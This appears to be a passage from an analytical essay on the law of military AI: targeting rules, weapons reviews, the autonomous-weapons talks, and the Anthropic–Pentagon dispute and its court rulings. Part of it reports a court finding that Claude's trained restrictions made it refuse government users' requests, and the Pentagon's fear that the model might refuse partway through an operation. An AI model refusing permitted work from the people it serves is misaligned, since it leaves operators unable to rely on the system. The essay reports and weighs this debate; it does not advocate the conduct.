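Even if the attack passes that test, Article 57 still requires the commander to look for a way to do less harm, for instance by jamming the radar for ten minutes, using a smaller warhead or waiting until the vehicle moves off. If a drone shows residents gathering in the street at ten to two and the expected harm has become excessive, the commander has to call off or suspend the attack.

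Lawyers judge all this by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, so a wrong estimate does not by itself make a strike unlawful. But what counts as feasible depends on how much time there was. A crew under missile fire may have seconds, whereas the planners of the Caracas raid had months and could have checked each fixed site several times, though it is not known whether they did. The Bundestag's research service thought too little was known about the civilian deaths to say whether anyone had committed a war crime. Even the number of civilian deaths is unclear. The research service cites press reports of 40, but by the later count from Venezuela's defence ministry, only four of the dead were not soldiers.

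Software can also raise the standard. If a program can compare this month's satellite picture with last year's in a few seconds, a commander who has it will struggle to argue that the comparison was not feasible. Military AI could help armed forces obey the law, as its supporters say, but this also makes it harder to excuse forces that have the tools and don't use them for that purpose.

### Does anyone have to review a language model?

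Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that are developing or buying a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. For a missile, this means studying test results, such as how often it misses and what its fragments do. Germany is a party to the Protocol, so it must carry out these reviews. Pakistan and the US signed the Protocol but did not ratify it. The Pentagon has nevertheless reviewed its weapons since the 1970s as a matter of policy.

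Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review new weapons, means or methods of warfare covers decision-support systems. The narrow view is that software that proposes targets injures nobody and is no more a weapon than a map or a telephone. Its supporters add that if every tool that informs an attack needed a review, the duty would extend even to spreadsheets. The broad view is that "means or method" must cover more than weapons, or the phrase would add nothing, and that a program that determines which buildings an army considers bombing affects civilians more than a new type of rifle does. Some lawyers take a middle position and would review software when staff use its output directly to choose or assess targets.

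The middle position seems the most workable. Under it, using Claude to translate a manual would need no review, but using it to rank a list of targets would. The procedure is still a poor fit for a general model, because officers can put the model to a new use by typing a new question, and suppliers replace models every few months. A review of Claude would have been little help in estimating the error rate of the models that replaced it in Maven.

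### State responsibility and war crimes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it owes reparation for their violations whether or not any individual was to blame, so the philosophers' responsibility gap does not arise for the state. If American forces unlawfully destroyed a house because of a program's mistake, the US would owe compensation just as it would for a soldier's mistake. But it would be difficult to find a court with the power to order payment.

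Individual criminal liability is narrower. Prosecutors normally have to prove that the accused intended to attack civilians, or launched an attack knowing the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Carelessness is generally not enough, and courts and scholars disagree about whether recklessness is. An officer who honestly believed a bad summary would probably have a defence, but one who knew the program was often wrong and deliberately avoided checking would be in a weaker position. Commanders can also be liable if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing.

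The International Criminal Court could in principle examine war crimes committed in Caracas, because Venezuela was a member at the time of the raid. The violation the scholars agree on most is the decision to attack. The court could not try American leaders for that decision, which falls under the crime of aggression, because its rules exclude that charge against citizens of states that have not joined.

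### The November conference on autonomous weapons

The UN's main talks on new rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting humanitarian law, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC and the UN have asked governments to ban those whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC said in August that a text drafted by government experts was already a sufficient basis for negotiations.

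The member states met in Geneva in the third week of November to decide whether to begin negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording became weaker during the week. The account appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, which favours a treaty, but it gives unusual detail about the closed-door talks. A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday the text became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. By two on Saturday morning it was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and by half past three delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

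The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and the members will then decide whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". That description has some merit, because the experts' previous task was to draft only elements of an instrument. But Russia or the US can still block a binding protocol when the drafting ends. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the outcome.

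Support for a treaty is broad, though sources differ on what the count of supporters includes. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, titled its count *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as either supporting one or being open to negotiating one. An even larger majority backed a resolution in October in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions carry political weight but do not bind states.

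The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* discusses weapons that apply force "without human intervention". A treaty on such weapons would not have covered what the Journal reported about Claude, and it would leave out both Claude and Maven as long as an officer approved each strike.

Campaigners sometimes blur the difference between autonomous weapons and decision support. After the conference, the director of Stop Killer Robots spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle", as Løvold reports. Much of the AI in the targeting cycle is decision support, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, used broader terms on 24 November when she told the Security Council that no weapon, "technology or method of war" should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

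### Talks that cover decision support

Governments have discussed AI of Claude's kind in other places, none of which is drafting binding rules.

| Forum | What it covers | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Autonomous weapons only | Two years to draft a text that may or may not bind states |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons only | Large majorities, no binding force |
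| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Military AI in general | Three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026 |
| A Coruña summit | Military AI in general, with a paragraph on decision support | A voluntary text with 45 endorsements |

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. The resolution affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life. A year later the Assembly called for the informal talks in Geneva, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the US voted against, according to the United Nations.

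The summit in A Coruña, Spain, took place on 4 and 5 February 2026, about a week before the Journal report. It was the third in a series on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, that began in The Hague in 2023. Its final text, REAIM (2026), covers decision-support systems, the kind of software at issue in Caracas. It states that these systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that how much a person needs to be involved depends partly on training and fatigue. It assigns legal responsibility to states and individuals, not machines. The text also calls for audit trails and legal reviews of AI-enabled "weapons, means, and methods of warfare", but this wording repeats the language of Article 36 and so does not resolve the dispute over decision support.

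A military that followed these recommendations would record what its officers asked a model and how they used the answer. But the recommendations are voluntary, and they limit information sharing to cases where it is "consistent with national security", so even a government that endorsed them could keep the records secret.

At first, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed the declaration. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), delegates blamed some of the hesitation on uncertainty about relations between the US and Europe. An adviser to the process added that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 states, still fewer than the 60 or more that endorsed the previous summit's text in Seoul. RSIS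 (2026) notes that the declaration was the first of the three summit texts to have neither American nor Chinese support.

### Germany, Pakistan and the United States

Germany is on the Spanish list. For some years it has favoured banning autonomous weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the rest. It has committed to the rules on AI, but Merz was reluctant to say whether the raid itself was legal, which would have meant criticising an ally.

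Pakistan also endorsed the A Coruña text. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons as early as 2013. On the second day of the November conference, it said the decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Its neighbour and rival, India, is richer and much stronger. India did not sign in A Coruña, and Pakistan would gain from rules that limited what India could build.

In 2023 the US launched its own voluntary declaration on military AI, which explicitly included decision-support systems, and it voted for the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. But it voted against the next one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". In Geneva it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.

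The American position rests on a serious argument. Existing law already covers attacks that use AI, as the radar example shows, and a treaty would achieve little if the states most likely to misuse the technology refused to join or cheated. Software is also much harder to inspect than missiles. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who supports responsible limits, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because each fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not. But this argument is weaker against the A Coruña text, which bans nothing and consists mostly of requests that armed forces test their systems, train their staff and keep records. The Pentagon could do all of that without giving an adversary an advantage.

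## Should an AI company be able to limit military use of its model?

Governments' talks on autonomous weapons will run until at least 2028, and nobody is negotiating binding rules for decision-support systems. For now, a supplier's contract is one of the few ways to set a legally binding limit on military AI. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded a contract without those two limits and excluded Claude from its systems when Anthropic refused. Stephen Bryen, the former US defence official, thought the Pentagon was right.

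### Bryen's case against Anthropic

Bryen's March article in Asia Times argues roughly as follows:

1. The military reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which contained Claude, to capture Maduro.
2. In February, Anthropic demanded that Palantir keep its system out of the surveillance of Americans and out of "kinetic (kill) operations". It also demanded to know how the military was using Claude.
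3. At the time, the military was using Palantir's software and Claude to plan the attack on Iran.
4. The Pentagon could not answer, because its plans are highly classified and Anthropic, a private company, has no security clearances.
5. If Anthropic had prevailed, it would have dangerously compromised the Iran operation. It would also have harmed intelligence support for Ukraine, other operations in Europe and the Pacific, and possibly protection from nuclear attack.
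6. The Pentagon has no legal obligation to accept a private company's demands when they endanger national security.

He concludes that Anthropic "came very close to causing a national security disaster".

Bryen misstates what Anthropic asked for. The company wanted to keep Claude out of weapons that fire without human involvement. "Kinetic operations" covers far more, including an airstrike a pilot carries out on a commander's orders. Amodei said in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and no published document shows the company asking for a ban on strikes. Bryen seems to have mixed up the contract talks with the question that an Anthropic executive reportedly put to Palantir after the raid.

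This mistake undermines his prediction of disaster. If Anthropic had prevailed, the terms under which the military was already using Claude would have stayed in force. By the military's account, people made the final decisions about what to strike in Iran, and nobody has reported that the planning involved mass surveillance of Americans, so neither limit would have stopped the operation. Bryen gives no evidence for the claim about nuclear attack.

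His point about clearances is also weak as stated. The US government routinely clears private contractors such as Lockheed Martin to handle secrets, so a private company can hold clearances. He also cites no source for saying that Anthropic had none. But a clearance doesn't give access to every secret. The Pentagon could have refused to tell even a cleared Anthropic employee what Claude did in Caracas if that person did not need to know.

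A better argument for Bryen's side is that a supplier can cause trouble without objecting to anything, because a commander may not know whether a contract term covers tomorrow's operation or whether the software will refuse an instruction halfway through it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential software keeping control over lawful military uses after the sale.

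Bryen also discusses the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. He plays down the precedent by saying that the threatened strike had been resolved before the Court heard the case. But the steelworkers went on strike after the ruling and stayed out for more than seven weeks, so the emergency was still real when the Court ruled against the president. Bryen is more convincing when he says that the Anthropic dispute is not about nationalisation, since the Pentagon stopped using the company's product and told its contractors to do the same, but did not try to take over the company.

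### What Anthropic's terms ruled out

Reports of the raid often quoted Anthropic's public usage policy, which forbids violent uses. But the looser terms for national security customers applied to the Pentagon's work, so using Claude in a deadly raid did not by itself break the rules.

| Use of Claude | Public usage policy | National security terms | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Restricted by the ban on surveillance | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
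| Helping to plan a strike that a person approves | Forbidden as facilitating violence | Outside the two remaining bans | Allowed if lawful |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |

According to Reuters, Anthropic defended the two limits it kept by saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The reliability argument could stop applying as models improve, but the rights argument would become more pressing, because better models can search through far more of people's messages and movements.

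The limit on autonomous weapons had little to do with how the Pentagon was using Claude at the time. As of March, staff used it much like a chatbot and had not connected it to any weapons. The two sides were mostly arguing about future uses and who would decide on them.

A contract term is a promise by the customer, and Anthropic cannot see whether military users keep it, whereas a restriction trained into the model makes Claude itself decline the task. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals court ruling on the dispute, gives the example of Claude refusing to help make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of general principles on subjects such as privacy and avoiding harm. The judges noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on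 more than one occasion".

That is the best evidence for the Pentagon's worry. However, a contract for "any lawful use" would not by itself resolve that worry, because the model could still refuse requests that the contract permits. The Pentagon would also need a model with different training, or enough testing to predict when its current model will refuse. The same is true with other suppliers, which also train their models to decline some requests.

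### From "any lawful use" to the exclusion of Claude

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a place in a $200 million AI contract in July 2025 and wanted to expand the relationship. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

The effect of allowing "any lawful use" depends on what the law forbids and who interprets it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits them after a review by senior officials, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. In practice, government lawyers would usually decide whether a use was lawful before anyone else knew about it. Most of the international lawyers who wrote about the Caracas raid did not consider it lawful, but the Trump administration did, so a contract for any lawful use would not have stopped the administration from using Claude there.

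Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, although WFMD reported that the same post gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. He accused it of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

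On 3 March, Hegseth made the formal decision under two laws. Anthropic received the notice by email a day later, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, within 180 days at most. *D.C. Circuit Review*, a commentary on the law blog Notice & Comment, contrasts this with letting the contract end and buying another model, which the Pentagon could have done. The label went further because it also covered other companies' work for the department.

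Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California over one law and at the appeals court in Washington over the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company pointed out that the Pentagon was calling Claude a danger while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. This makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon feared sudden sabotage. But the Pentagon was fighting a war, and no other large language model was publicly known to be running on its classified networks. Removing Claude overnight might have been riskier than keeping it for a while.

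Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the ban, but on 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the exclusion before hearing the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's choice of AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness", MeriTalk reported. National Review, a conservative magazine, disagreed in *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* and called the label "plain old bullying".

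At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pressed the company's lawyer harder. Four months later, Katsas wrote the ruling against Anthropic, and Henderson dissented.

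### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law lets an agency exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to spy on its users or "deny" or disrupt its operation. The law clearly covers a foreign spy who hides a chip in a server. The judges had to decide whether it also covers an American company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks.

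Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao decided that it does. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On those definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

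Suppose a manufacturer sells trucks with speed limiters to the army and describes the limiters in the contract. Under the majority's definitions, the manufacturer is controlling how the trucks operate to deny the driver some speeds. Most people would not call that manipulating the trucks, since the army knew what it was buying. They might feel differently if the manufacturer could change the limit every time it serviced a truck.

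The judges were worried about something like this. Anthropic told the court in April that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. It also said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". This is a fair description of the Pentagon's position, because a military that never updates its software falls behind. But Pentagon staff could test a new version before installing it and keep the old one if the new one refused too much. That would not catch every problem, but it would make a sudden failure during an operation much less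 likely.

The 2018 law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each possible use of Claude by each contractor. It also excused the Pentagon for not giving Anthropic advance notice, reasoning that this had made no difference because the company had been able to respond later and Hegseth had rejected its response in June.

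Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", she argued that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes. The Clearinghouse's summary wrongly states that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition.

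Both readings have some support in the text. The majority could point out that Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But Henderson's reading better explains why Congress listed hostile acts at all. If "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, nearly every software company manipulates its products, and the law would let an agency treat almost any disagreement over features as a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

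### Two courts, two views of the motive

Judge Lin had ruled differently a month earlier, on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and called the Pentagon's file on the matter "slim".

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | A label under a narrower procurement law, Trump's ban across government, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law |
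| Result | Set aside the label and blocked both bans | Upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, but its disagreement with Lin about motive is harder to reconcile. Katsas relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and in January Amodei published a long article calling for limits on AI-powered weapons. The Pentagon kept negotiating anyway, and excluded the company only after it refused the contract term. Katsas concluded that the refusal, not the advocacy, had caused the exclusion.

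This is a persuasive reason to exclude Claude from military systems, but it explains less well why Hegseth forbade contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. A contractor that uses Claude to answer questions about employees' holidays does not put a military operation at risk. The courts may have differed partly because Lin had to consider that ban and the D.C. Circuit did not.

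Bryen warned in March that Anthropic's investors, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, could lose defence contracts under Hegseth's order. Lin's ruling removed much of that threat. Other government agencies can still use Claude, and the exclusion covers contractors only in their work for the Pentagon. Some companies may stop using Claude anyway. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

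### What the ruling says about the raid

The September ruling did not confirm that the military had used Claude to capture Maduro, though some people took it as official confirmation. Martinez cites David Alandete, a White House correspondent who wrote on X that the ruling had confirmed Claude's involvement.

In their summary of the case, the judges wrote that a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's prohibitions barred using Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation". They did not name the operation or describe Claude's task. They relied largely on Emil Michael's memorandum justifying the exclusion, in which he wrote that the Anthropic executive's question had raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

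According to Bot Mutiny, the opinion also mentions media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in capturing Maduro. Anthropic itself had put those reports into the court record, and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The passage makes it likely that the operation was the Caracas raid, but the judges repeated the reports without confirming them, and the reports relied on unnamed sources. The court was deciding whether the Pentagon had reasonable grounds for doubting its supplier, so it did not need to decide what Claude had done.

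The judges' summary refers to an "ongoing" operation, but the Caracas raid lasted about two and a half hours, and most reports say the executive asked about it afterwards. The summary is also more definite about the dispute than Lin, who found that the Pentagon's file did not show what the executive's concern was.

In an earlier order, issued in April, the same three judges wrote that the Pentagon had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They did not name the operations in that order either.

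### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Given that record, the September ruling may not last, though three cases are a small sample.

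Anthropic has attracted support from groups that rarely agree with each other. The September opinion lists fifteen outside briefs on its side, including ones from retired military officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges, and one on the Pentagon's side, from Thayer. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta and others urged the full court in October to take the case. Some supporters have their own interests. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies whose members sell to the government, warns that the ruling could allow the 2018 law to be used to coerce suppliers. But the retired officers had no obvious commercial reason to weaken the Pentagon's control over its software.

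### Is a company's limit any use?

Even people who think Anthropic had the right to refuse may doubt that companies should set the rules of war. Voters did not choose Amodei, and a government that needed its suppliers' permission for each operation could not defend the country. Hegseth appealed to this worry with the word "veto", which exaggerates what the two limits did. Anthropic offered a product with two restrictions that the Pentagon knew about, and did not ask to approve operations. The Pentagon was free to buy another product.

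Companies can also easily remove their own limits. After Google left Project Maven, it promised not to develop AI for weapons, but Bryen notes that Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, and could do so again if it wanted the contract back.

Competitors can undermine a company's limit even if the company keeps it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on the night of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. Chief executive Sam Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes. It prohibited using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since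 the Pentagon writes that policy, this limit is much weaker than Anthropic's. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard a few days earlier.

In March, some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity. Henderson's dissent suggests why people at rival companies might worry. She wrote that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

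Congress could settle much of this question by deciding which uses of AI are unlawful. "Any lawful use" would then exclude those uses for every supplier, and nobody would have to depend on the convictions of one company's management. Until Congress does so, a supplier's refusal can at least reveal a disagreement. Without Amodei's refusal, the public would probably know much less about what the Pentagon wanted permission to do.

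### Countries that buy American models

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the dispute could not have taken this shape in Europe. That is true of its legal form at least, because the 2018 law is American. But a European defence ministry that buys an American model could face the same practical problem with less power to solve it.

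The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that reshapes its model with every new version. That argument is stronger for a foreign customer. The Pentagon is a very large buyer, and the US government can pass laws that bind Anthropic. Germany or Pakistan could cancel a contract, but neither could easily force an American company to keep a model running or change how it behaves. In 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

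A foreign buyer also has to consider what Washington might demand of the supplier. After the September ruling, an American company that wants Pentagon contracts has good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms. But it might sell the American military a model with few restrictions and sell other countries the standard version, with a usage policy that forbids most military work.

A buyer can protect itself by choosing a model that it can download and run on its own computers. Neither the developer nor a foreign government can then change or withdraw the model remotely. The strongest models are usually not available this way, so the buyer gives up some quality, and it needs its own staff to maintain and test the software. Buying from several suppliers is easier, but if all are American, they may all come under the same pressure.

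The two limits also differ in whom they protect. A ban on fully autonomous weapons could protect people of any nationality, but the ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, and Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. If Claude read months of intercepted Venezuelan conversations before the raid, as is plausible, Anthropic's terms permitted it.
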